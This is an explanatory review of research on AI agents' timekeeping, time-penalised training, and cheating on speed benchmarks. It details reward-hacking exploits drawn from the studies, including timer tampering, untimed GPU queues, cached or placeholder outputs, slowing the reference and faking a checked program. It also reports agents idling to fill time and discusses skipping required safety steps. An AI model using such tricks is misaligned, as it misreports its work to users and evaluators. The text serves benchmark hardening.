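The researchers drew $\gamma$ at random between 0.1 and 0.65, which puts a large penalty on lookups. Always looking something up raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but lowered the average reward from 0.226 to 0.213. When Qwen3-8B could decide for itself whether to look something up, its reward was 0.283 and its accuracy 50.1%. Giving it an estimate of its chance of answering correctly from memory raised the reward to 0.293 and the accuracy to 51.2%. The policy with the highest reward under this penalty was therefore less accurate than always looking things up.

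The estimate had to come from outside the model because its stated confidence was unreliable, differing from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A statistical correction reduced the gap to about 3 points. The model could do the calculation itself. In a simple game of finding a prize in one of three boxes, it followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when it was given the probabilities and in 23% when it wasn't.

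### What happens when training puts a price on time?

Developers can include a time penalty in the reward for reinforcement learning. Its effect depends on which attempts they penalize. Suppose a careful approach takes 20 steps and succeeds 70% of the time, while a quick guess takes 2 steps and succeeds 40% of the time. A success earns 1 point, and each penalized step subtracts 0.02 points. Penalizing every attempt favors the quick guess, which averages 0.36 points against 0.30 for the careful approach. Penalizing only successful attempts favors the careful approach, which then averages 0.42 points against 0.38.

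If a penalty for each step applies to every attempt, the careful approach scores 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 on average and the guess scores 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36, so training pushes the model towards guessing. If the same penalty per step applies only to successful attempts, the careful approach scores 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 on average and the guess scores 0.40 × 0.96 ≈ 0.38, so training favours the careful approach.

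*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) compared four rewards in training an agent that works in rounds. All four versions started from the same model and trained for 1,000 steps:

| Reward | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Success only | 83% |
| Success and a bonus for fewer rounds | 75% |
| Success and a cost for latency | 87% |
| All three | 79% |

The bonus for fewer rounds lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points in both comparisons, while the latency penalty didn't lower it. Each success rate comes from 100 test runs, so one 8-point drop could be chance, but two make that less likely. The paper suggests that the agent learned to treat using fewer rounds as a goal in itself. It often tried a familiar approach before looking at the evidence, which worked poorly in new situations. The latency penalty may have been safer because a quick look at the evidence takes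 little time but uses a whole round.

The bonus made the agent faster. At its best point in training, the agent succeeded within five rounds in 80% of runs, compared with 67% for the version with the latency penalty. Its success rate fell only later in training. At their best points, all four versions succeeded in 87–90% of runs, so a developer who had tested regularly and stopped training in time could have avoided most of this drop.

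Ding and colleagues also trained a model on a reward that shrinks with each action. The model had to read a data file of unknown format and could test its assumptions before running its program. Training raised accuracy from 95.8% to 99.7% and reduced the number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13. But the model always tested first, even when running the program right away would have reduced the reward less. The study did not train a version without the penalty for each action, so the higher accuracy may come from practice with the task.

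Ma and colleagues instead trained their model with a deadline. Late answers receive no reward, and correct answers given on time receive slightly more if the model has used more of the allowed time, which avoids rewarding haste once the model can meet the deadline. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model with three quarters of the time it normally needed. On difficult competition mathematics, training raised the share of problems finished on time from 30% to 53%, but raised the share solved correctly only from 27% to 33%. On easier mathematics problems, the share finished on time rose from 48% to 56%, and the share solved correctly rose from 42% to 52%.

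## Can agents judge and control how long they take?

A deadline only helps an agent that can tell how much time has passed. A language model has no clock of its own, and the text it reads and writes doesn't show elapsed time unless someone adds that information.

According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, a model can learn from its training data how long tasks take people, and the harness can put the current time in the prompt, but the model can't observe how fast it is running or how long it has been writing. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's service and 20 seconds on a home graphics card, and the model's input would be identical in all three cases.

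Agents have more evidence of how much time has passed, because it accumulates in their history as they work. *AgentTime* reports time information in every log it examined. Test programs print how many seconds they took, and file listings show when each file last changed, so an agent can estimate elapsed time by comparing an early listing with a later one. Most agents can also run a command that prints the time.

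The length of the history also gives a clue to how long a run took. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events correlated with running time at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. The agents' own estimates after the run correlated at 0.86 and 0.48, so counting events would have tracked running time about as well as asking the agent.

### Can agents tell how long they took?

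*AgentTime* tests whether agents can estimate how long a finished run took, work for a requested time, and forecast how long a task will take them. Its 222 tasks come from 18 benchmarks and range from multiple-choice science questions to research projects that can take days. The agents are Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort. The researchers removed the benchmarks' time limits and kept the timer outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent works, but the agent can still look up the time.

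They measure errors as factors, so that estimates of 5 and 20 minutes for a 10-minute run both count as a miss by a factor of 2. For $n$ runs with true durations $T_i$ and estimates $\hat T_i$, the typical miss is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\ln\frac{\hat T_i}{T_i}\right|\right)$$

To test hindsight, the researchers asked each agent how long its finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. When Sol could see the full history, its estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the models were instead given a transcript without timestamps or other explicit time cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. At first, Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers.

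Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without them, the typical miss on stripped transcripts was 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The difference may arise because longer runs leave more traces of work to base a guess on. The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' encrypted reasoning, so the missing time cues may not explain all of the increase in error.

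The older models in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* did badly at the same exercise. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for responses that had taken 19. In a small test with tools, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for runs that had lasted ten minutes. These models received no timing information, so their results are more comparable to Sol's with the stripped transcript than to its near-perfect hindsight. Both sets of results fit the explanation that models infer elapsed time from written evidence and do poorly without it.

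### Can agents work for a set time?

In the main experiment in *AgentTime*, each agent attempted each task three times in fresh sessions. The prompt ended with an instruction to work for "a full" period, which was typically four times as long in each version as in the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest requested period was 60 hours. Nothing forced the agent to stop at the requested time, and a run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of it.

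| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical miss (factor) | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Increase in running time when the request is 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

The last row compares runs of the same task. This matters because the researchers made longer requests for harder tasks, which take longer anyway. With $D$ for the requested time and $T$ for the actual one, they fitted

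$$\log T = \alpha + \beta \log D$$

within each task. An agent that always scales its work to the request has $\beta = 1$, and one that ignores the request has $\beta = 0$. Fable's $\beta$ was 0.24, and $16^{0.24} \approx 1.9$.

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed rather than for as long as requested. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time affected how long it worked much more on open-ended tasks such as optimising a program, where there is always something left to improve ($\beta = 0.77$, compared with 0.16 on the other benchmarks). Even so, on one optimisation task it worked for only 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 when asked for 40, and 61 when asked for 150.

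Astra's misses were mostly small overruns on short requests. The 5% margin is strict for these, since a run meant to last 75 seconds has to end between about 71 and 79 seconds, and a single model call can take longer than that window.

One of Fable's runs shows that an agent with access to a clock can still lose track of time. The researchers asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then began to pace itself from that reading, and answered after 15 minutes. An agent can check the time only by calling a tool, so it gets no warning during a long stretch of thought.

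### Does the harness explain the gap?

Fable ran in a different harness from the other two, which could have caused the gap. So the researchers also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. The table covers the 98 runs per model that they could compare across the two harnesses.

| Agent | On time | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 0.07 |
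| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 0.78 |

Changing the harness moved $\beta$ by about 0.15, while the gap between the models was about 0.7 in either harness. The model therefore accounts for most of the difference in how strongly the agents respond to a request.

The share of on-time runs is more sensitive to the set-up, and Astra's fell by more than half in Claude Code. Some of that drop may come from the connection, because the swapped runs went through an intermediary service. Astra's steps took a median of 25 seconds through that service, which is a third of the time available when the request is for 75 seconds. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through the same service, 7 were on time, compared with 12 over the direct connection.

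### What do agents do with the extra time?

Agents usually did no better when given more time. *AgentTime* compares each task's score at the longest requested time with its score at the shortest. The longest was typically sixteen times the shortest. The scores were equal on 62–64% of tasks, and the longer run scored higher on 23–25%. For Fable, these results are little evidence about whether more time helps, because its longer runs usually took less than twice as long as its shorter ones.

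Astra worked about twelve times longer and improved on 23% of tasks. Its score must have fallen on about 13%, which suggests that some of the gains were also due to chance, since each agent ran only once per request. Many tasks also left little room for improvement. Nearly a quarter are exam questions, and Astra answered 96% of the questions in one of the two sets correctly. On other tasks, stopping early lowered the score. In one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

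The researchers also read transcripts to find out how agents filled the time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs they could classify (9%), the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the period was over. The 158 include exam questions and runs that weren't on time. In the 49 on-time runs on tasks that required more than answering a question, Astra slept in 14 (29%), re-checked earlier work in 24, and was still making progress near the end in 11. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 such runs, and Fable was still making progress near the end in all four of its runs.

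Some of the re-checking may have been useful, and an agent that has finished has few other ways to obey an instruction to work for a full hour. But the on-time figure counts sleeping as perfect timekeeping, and a user who wanted the result would have been better off if the agent had stopped and reported that it was done.

*AgentTime* instructed agents only to fill a period of time, not to minimise it, so a high score means that an agent can match a requested duration, possibly by waiting. The experiment can't show whether Astra would also be good at finishing as soon as possible, or whether it would save time by cutting waste or useful checks. The requests for short durations come closest to asking for speed, but "a full 75 seconds" sets no upper limit, so an agent that overran to finish the task may have understood the user correctly.

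The study is also limited to three agents from two companies at one effort setting, and only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. The on-time transcripts come mostly from three of the 18 benchmarks, so the share of sleeping runs could be quite different on other work.

### Why do agents expect to take longer than they do?

When agents forecast how long a task will take, they have no history to read yet. *AgentTime* asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it, then timed a separate run without a requested duration. Sol's forecast was too high for 83% of tasks, Astra's for 66% and Fable's for 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median run took 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable.

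Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, although it missed requested durations by a factor of only 1.18. An agent can check the clock and adjust while it fills a set period, but it cannot correct a forecast this way.

A forecast can also be accurate by chance. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most of a set of programming tasks. Opus looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so its similar predictions were about four times too high.

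*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* found larger errors on 68 short tasks without tools. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The models probably drew on how long people take, because they predicted up to minutes for responses that took seconds. (Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses bore no relation to the actual times.)

Newer models may be only part of the reason for the smaller errors in *AgentTime*. When GPT-5 ran at high instead of minimal effort, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times, mainly because its runs took longer, which brought them closer to human durations. The agents in *AgentTime* ran at maximum effort on much longer tasks, so their forecasts may look better partly because the agents are slow.

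Both papers suggest that models can tell which tasks take longer when the durations differ clearly. In *AgentTime*, forecasts rose almost in proportion to actual durations. In the earlier study, the models were almost always right on random pairs, where one task usually took at least twice as long as the other. Telling minutes from hours is easier still. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs chosen to mislead, in which the task labelled harder finished sooner, often by a second or less.

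### Estimating what is left

A forecast made at the start can't take account of how the work is going. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for a new estimate at every turn. They recorded complete runs by five models, replayed each run up to a given turn, and asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost. The model could also declare the task impossible. Because the runs were already finished, making the estimates didn't add to the cost being predicted.

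Three of the four environments (a box-pushing puzzle, web search and software repairs) measured resource use mainly in tokens. The fourth, a simulated warehouse, used money, weeks and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, wrong estimates were more often too low than too high. Even on successful runs, the estimated range contained the true value at most about half the time. Models that were better at a task didn't always estimate better. On web search, Claude Opus 4.7 solved more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76% against 71%), but its ranges contained the true value less often (23% against 37%).

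These token estimates are too low, while the forecasts in minutes in *AgentTime* are too high. The difference is more likely to come from the unit than from asking in the middle of a run, because Lin and colleagues also got estimates that were too low when they asked for a single number at the start. Training data contain many human durations, which can inflate a guess in minutes, but people don't measure their work in tokens.

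An agent can make both errors in the same run. Suppose it expects to write 3,000 more tokens and to need 10 minutes, but it writes 6,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second and finishes in 2 minutes. Its token estimate was half the actual count, and its time estimate was five times the actual time. Neither study asked an agent for both estimates, so this explanation is untested.

The optimism is most wasteful when a run is going to fail. After using 60% of the budget on such runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time. Their warnings came late, but if the harness had stopped each run at the first "impossible", it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. On web search it would have saved almost nothing, because those runs ended before a warning came.

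Training improved the yes-or-no judgement far more than the numerical estimates. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at predicting whether it could still solve the puzzle. Even after further training, the ranges it predicted for the remaining cost contained the true value only 47% of the time.

### Do agents notice when information has gone stale?

An agent may be able to read a timestamp without realising that it matters. Suppose a user books a flight through an agent and later asks whether the booking still stands. After a minute, the agent can answer from its history, and checking again would waste time. After a week, it should check again because an answer from its history could be wrong.

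Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test called TicToc from 1,864 such conversations, each with a short, a medium and a long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and scored the models by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of needed calls made} + \text{share of needless calls avoided}\right)$$

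An agent that always checks scores 50%, and so does one that never checks.

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%, even though the test contained only cases that people found clear. Timestamps led most models to make more calls, both needed and needless. These models also made more calls in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests they used the number of turns as a substitute for elapsed time.

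Agents make much better use of timestamps in *AgentTime* than in TicToc, but in *AgentTime* they are asked directly about time. In TicToc, the user asks about a flight or a share price, and the agent has to realise that the time gap matters. The Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. The models in TicToc are also older, so newer ones may do better.

Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably but most others very little. Cheng and colleagues got large improvements by training small open models on part of the data, though they tested these models only on the same kind of conversation.

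### How long should an agent wait for a background job?

When an agent starts a job that runs in the background, it has to decide when to look for the result. Frequent checks fill its history with "not finished yet", and a long sleep delays the task. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, simulated three jobs on a computer cluster, with average durations of 35, 45 and 55 seconds. The agent chose how long to sleep and then checked. They scored it by

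$$\text{regret} = N \times \exp\left(\frac{T_{\text{found}} - T_{\text{done}}}{T_{\text{done}}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of checks, $T_{\text{done}}$ is when the job finished and $T_{\text{found}}$ is when the agent found out. The best possible score is 1.

This formula gives little weight to time. If a job takes 40 seconds, an agent that checks every 10 seconds sees immediately that it has finished and scores 4. An agent that sleeps for 90 seconds and checks once wastes 50 seconds but gets a better score, about 3.5.

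Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited a long time at first and shortened their waits over 12 rounds with feedback, while GPT-5.1's waits were close to the right length from the start. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time. Its scores were competitive because 60 seconds happened to be long enough for these jobs, but the same fixed wait would fail on a job that takes ten minutes.

She and colleagues conclude that agents can learn to time their waits. But the agents' prompt included instructions to start with a cautious wait and then reduce it by, for example, 10–20% at a time, so a falling curve partly shows that they followed instructions.

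In a longer run, the model Kimi K2 first waited 60 seconds for the slowest job, 90 for the middle one and 120 for the fastest, the reverse of the correct order. By round 21 it had cut its wait for the middle job to 45 seconds, which matched the average. In round 24 it cut the wait to 40 seconds, reasoning that the system had become more efficient, but only its own waits had become shorter. The feedback listed how long it had slept and how often it had checked, but not when the job had finished. A harness that recorded finishing times would have given the agent the number it was trying to guess.

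## How do agents score as fast without doing the work faster?

An agent can earn a good time through metric gaming, just as it can earn a good success rate. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests that time a program the agent has written, not the agent itself. The programs are usually kernels, small programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics chip (GPU), such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The usual score is the speed-up over a reference program:

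$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{t_{\text{stop}} - t_{\text{start}}}$$

$T_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference program's running time, and the other two terms are the clock readings before and after the agent's program runs. Measuring the agent's own completion time also requires two clock readings and a check of the result, so similar tricks are possible, though some are much harder.

### Four things an agent can corrupt

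An agent can tamper with the clock, the boundary of the timed period, the amount of work done, or the scoring rule. The table illustrates each using the double-spacing task and a timed program.

| Corrupted part | Double-spacing task | Timed program | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | The agent sets the computer's clock back | The program changes the timing function so that it reports almost no time | Keep the clock where the agent can't reach it |
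| Boundary | The agent reports that it is done while a background script is still editing | The program calculates where the timer isn't looking, or before it starts | Stop the clock only when all work has ended |
| Amount of work | The agent changes only the paragraph that the test checks | The program returns a stored answer | Use fresh inputs and check the output of the timed run |
| Scoring rule | The agent gives up early to protect its efficiency score | The program slows down the reference | Measure the reference separately and test the formula on bad strategies |

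Agents can also exploit the scoring rule by using redundant sub-agents to inflate a speed-up ratio. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told a model to cheat on a test that measured a program's speed-up over a reference program. Because the speed-up also rises if the reference gets slower, the model gave the reference pointless extra work, and the test reported a speed-up of 93,862.

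### An 18-fold speed-up with no gain

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to speed up the 250 programs in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, with the speed-up as the reward. In an early version, the overall speed-up reached 18 times, but 82 of the 250 generated programs exploited the timing method. A GPU can work through several queues of jobs at once, and the timer measured only the main one. These programs put their calculation in another queue, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still working.

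If the 18 is a plain average and the other 168 programs were no faster than the originals, the 82 must have averaged about 53. A minority of programs can therefore produce a high average.

The model also wrote programs that stored earlier results and returned one whenever a new input occupied the same place in memory. The stored result was usually wrong for the new input, but occasionally it was close enough to pass. Other programs solved a smaller problem than the task specified. Others returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check accessed it, after the timer had stopped. Outside users discovered this last method and reported it on GitHub.

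Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt weren't enough to stop the timing exploit, so they made the timer wait for every queue. They also checked that the output was real, had another model inspect sudden jumps in reward, and limited how much a single high reward could influence training. The final system had a mean speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. These changes also affected what the model learned, so the fall from 18 to 3.12 doesn't show exactly how much of the earlier speed-up came from cheating.

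### Which exploits are most common?

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, had agents optimise 235 calculations taken from AI models. The agents submitted programs over several rounds and could build on each other's valid work. Of roughly 4,060 submissions, the researchers rejected 589 (14.5%):

| Exploit | Rejected submissions | Corrupted part |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with lower precision than required | 259 | Amount of work |
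| Changing the timing functions | 134 | Clock |
| Working in a queue the timer doesn't watch | 100 | Boundary |
| Returning a stored result | 67 | Amount of work |
| All others | 29 | Mostly boundary or amount of work |

Direct tampering with the clock made up less than a quarter of the rejections. Lower precision, the most defensible type, made up 44%. Without it, the rejection rate would be about 8%.

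The 14.5% comes from one optimisation system on one benchmark, so other systems might cheat more or less often. It includes only what the checks caught, and some rejections may have been mistakes because the checks included a language model that read the submitted code.

One rejected technique used a feature that records a series of GPU calculations and replays it. The first pass did the calculation and left the right answer in memory, but the recording missed the calculation. The timed replays therefore did nothing and left that answer in place. An honest programming error could have the same effect, but a benchmark has to reject the result either way because the measured time doesn't include the work.

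### When is a shortcut a real optimisation?

Doing less work isn't gaming in itself. One of the best programs from Li and colleagues multiplies a table of numbers by another that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program multiplies the zeros too, but the new program skips them and runs 64 times as fast. Its answer is still right for every input the task allows.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a program by GPT-5.5 that also skips work but fails this test. The task was to replace every negative number with zero. KernelBench's test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the program checked whether the input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed with a reported speed-up of 374, but would have given wrong results to a user whose input contained negative numbers.

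Lower precision falls between these cases. Many GPUs have a mode that rounds numbers slightly before multiplying them, which is much faster and usually accurate enough for AI models. Whether a program may use it depends on the specification, and benchmarks differ:

- Lin and colleagues reject unauthorised reductions in precision, but allow some if the input and output formats match and the result stays within a tight margin of error.
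- Zhang and colleagues switch the fast mode on for the reference program as well, so using it no longer looks like an achievement.
- Zhong and colleagues count an attack on KernelBench as successful only from a reported speed-up of 12, partly because a few programs with 10- to 12-fold speed-ups relied on this mode and were arguably legitimate.

The choice of reference can affect a measured speed-up more than outright cheating. On tasks that chain several operations, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.67 to 0.88 when Zhang and colleagues turned on the reference's fast mode. Extra correctness tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. Over all tasks, the two changes together reduced its average speed-up from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were slower on average than the standard software.

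Reusing stored results is another borderline case. If users often send the same input twice, returning the stored answer saves them time. The measured speedup is misleading only if the test repeats an input that would be new in normal use, or if the specification requires a full calculation on each run, as it did in *CUDA-L1*.

Whether a shortcut counts as finishing faster can also depend on the purpose of the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must search for a way to sort 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The agent wrote down a published solution with 60 comparisons and received full marks. A user who needed the solution would be happy to get it so quickly, but a researcher measuring how well the agent searches would learn nothing from the result.

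### Shortcuts that the agent didn't take

Shao and colleagues call a score misleading only if there is evidence that the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the shortcut raised the score. An exposed answer file, for example, doesn't make a score misleading if the agent never opened it.

Two programming tasks from the benchmark AutoLab serve as controls. In one, the agent had to write a fast program for matching records from two tables. It could have taken the answer immediately from files containing the expected number of matches and a checksum, a short code computed from the correct output. The agent didn't read those files and wrote a genuine program.

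In the other, it had to sort 50 million numbers quickly. The test used the same numbers in all five timed trials, so a program could have sorted them once and returned the stored result in the remaining four. The agent wrote a program that sorted them every time.

Both tasks are among the 24 of 36 AutoLab tasks in which Shao and colleagues found a usable shortcut. The paper's abstract describes this two-thirds figure as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but the paper's controls show that it counts tasks where a shortcut was available, whether or not an agent used it. In a third task, the agent could have read the correct answers to the final test, but the records don't show whether it did.

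The controls don't show that the tests are safe either, because the audit covers only one run per task, and another run or a stronger agent might take the shortcut. Shao and colleagues constructed an example in which a test used the same inputs for an untimed warm-up and for the measurement. The program stored its results during the warm-up, then looked them up during the measurement in about 0.009 milliseconds. The code looked like an ordinary optimisation, and only someone who knew how the test worked could see the problem. A tester should repair such a test, but shouldn't discount a score without evidence that the agent used the flaw.

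### How well do the defences work?

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs the generated program in software that serves a language model and measures how quickly the model responds. The timer runs in a separate process that the program can't change. If the program postpones its calculation, the delay either shows up in the response time or makes the output wrong. This should stop most clock and boundary exploits, but that is inferred from the design, not from a measured drop in cheating. The method is less sensitive than timing the calculation alone, because the calculation is only part of the response time. If the calculation takes a tenth of that time, doubling its speed shortens the response by only 5%.

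Stricter timing can also rule out legitimate techniques. Lin and colleagues ban the use of several queues, although using them can make some programs run faster. They accept the loss because they expect it to be small for the large calculations in their benchmark.

**Fresh inputs and checks of the output.** Zhang and colleagues also tested each program on inputs that were three times as large, a hundredth of the size, or negative. A program that failed any of these tests no longer counted, which lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up on single-operation tasks from 1.37 to 1.17. But they still measured speed on the original inputs, so a program could detect those inputs and take a shortcut only on them. To rule this out, a tester has to use new inputs in the timed run and check the output of that same run.

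Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, combine several such measures in a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips. It covers 53 calculations and guards against five kinds of exploit:

- passing the work to existing library programs
- moving it to the computer's main processor
- storing or hard-coding answers
- returning placeholders
- tampering with the timer

Each calculation comes with 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones for the planned leaderboard. The benchmark can also repeat a test with altered inputs, which would expose a program that returns its earlier answer, but this option is off by default. Programs submitted as compiled machine code still need manual review because they are hard to check automatically. Gao and colleagues don't report how many exploits these defences stop.

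**Physical limits.** A chip can do only so many operations and move only so much data per second. A calculation therefore can't take less time than

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

One calculation in *SOL-ExecBench* moves about 126 megabytes on a chip that can move 8 terabytes per second, which takes at least 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so the calculation can't finish in less than that. A reported time of 0.01 milliseconds would be impossible and would trigger a review. However, a program that takes 0.5 milliseconds could report 0.1, which is still above the minimum, without raising suspicion.

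Lin and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both investigate results below the limit instead of rejecting them automatically, because the limit is an estimate and may be wrong. For example, the method in *SOL-ExecBench* uses the size of the input but not its values, so it can miss a legitimate saving when the data contain many repeated numbers.

**Transcript review.** Shao and colleagues used a language model to look for shortcuts in the records of finished runs. On 53 science runs that people had also labelled, it found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied the solution from a published source, and it wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest runs. Timing exploits may be harder to spot than copied answers, since storing a result or using another queue is normal programming.

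### Attack and repair

Testers can search for loopholes before agents find them. Zhong and colleagues automated this search with three roles. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the task, a fixer changes the test to block the exploit, and a solver checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The cycle then repeats. The hacker may read the test's code, and fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

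On KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and the fixer, and a stored reference solution stood in for the solver. The researchers then measured how many attacks by stronger models got through:

| Attack | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, using published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finding its own | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, finding its own | 61% | 0% |

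The zeros are limited evidence that the repairs work. The researchers generated the attacks once and tried the same programs on each version of the test, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the repairs. The in-loop hacker was still finding new exploits when the process ended. All the attacks targeted one task, although the other 99 tasks in that part of KernelBench use the same test code. An attack counted only if it showed at least a 12-fold speed-up, so a fake 3-fold gain would not have counted.

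The final repaired version at first also rejected every honest solution in the evaluation, because the stored reference solution didn't use a standard method that the other solutions relied on. After the fixer relaxed two of the checks, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's passed, about the same as before hardening, and all the attacks still failed. The same relaxation in an earlier version had let 61% of Gemini's own attacks through, so each version needs to be tested against both attacks and honest solutions.

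The method was much less effective on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents do varied work on a command line. The success rate fell from 50% to 39% for published exploits and from 39% to 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks. The pass rate for honest solutions also fell, from 76% to 65%. Each task has its own checks, so fixing one task's checks helps the others less. Changing the check can't fix some flaws. In one task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

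### What carries over to timing the agent?

Tampering with the clock should be the easiest of these exploits to prevent when a test times the agent itself. The timer can run where the agent can't reach it, as in *AgentTime*, and a harness can log every model call. Stored answers are also less useful here than in a kernel test, which may run the same program dozens of times, because an agent usually does a task once per run. They become a problem if files from one run survive into the next, so testers should reset the environment between runs.

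An agent could look faster than it is by starting a background script and ending its turn, so that the script finishes the work after the clock has stopped. The tester can prevent this by waiting for all such scripts to finish before stopping the clock, or by checking the result as it stands when the agent ends its turn.

The check of the result is probably the weakest part of a speed test. Zhong and colleagues told three frontier models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks, and the models found a way to pass without doing the work in 323 of them (16%). Asked to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions, one agent instead replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected answer. In a speed test, a fake like this could give an agent a short completion time as well as a pass. The models were told to cheat, so the 16% measures only the opportunity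 to cheat.

An agent can be credited with a false success without using a trick. Shao and colleagues found a run in which the agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, but a scoring fault gave it full marks, so a timer would have recorded a very fast success.

Shao and colleagues classified 352 misleading runs by cause. Only 6 were caused by faults in the evaluation process, a category that includes timing loopholes. In 303, the agent had used an answer that was already public. Most of the 352 runs came from one set of science questions, so the proportions may be quite different in tests of speed. Neither audit measured completion times, so they can't show how often agents get a short time this way.

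A plausibility limit can help here too. If an agent made twelve model calls one after another and the provider's log shows that each took at least 2 seconds, the run must have lasted at least 24 seconds. A recorded completion time of 15 seconds would mean the timer or the log is wrong.

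## Does time pressure make agents break rules?

An agent can also finish sooner by skipping a step that a rule requires, such as a backup, a confirmation or a request for permission. The result and the recorded time are both real. Users who ask for a quick result rarely list the steps the agent must keep, and a test that checks only the result and the time won't detect that one was skipped.

### What the missing backup does to the score

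Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from a database as fast as possible. Before anything is deleted, the shop's rules require a backup, which takes 40 seconds, and the owner's confirmation, which takes 60. Finding and deleting the duplicates takes another 50 seconds. Agent A follows the rules and finishes in 150 seconds, while Agent B skips both required steps and finishes in 50. Both leave the same correct database.

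Let the score be the reference time divided by the agent's time, with 50 seconds as the reference because that is the fastest way to a correct database. To make the rules a condition of success, the tester adds a factor $k_i$, which is 1 if the agent kept every rule in task $i$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,k_i\,\frac{h_i}{T_i}$$

As before, $r_i$ is 1 for a correct result, $h_i$ is the reference time and $T_i$ is the agent's time.

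| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Result and time only | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 points off for breaking rules | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Rules as a condition of success | 0.33 | 0 |
| The same, with a reference time that includes the required steps | 1.00 | 0 |

B stays ahead of A under a fixed penalty because the time B saves is worth more than the points it loses. The condition puts A ahead, but the reference time also has to change, or A will still look three times slower than necessary.

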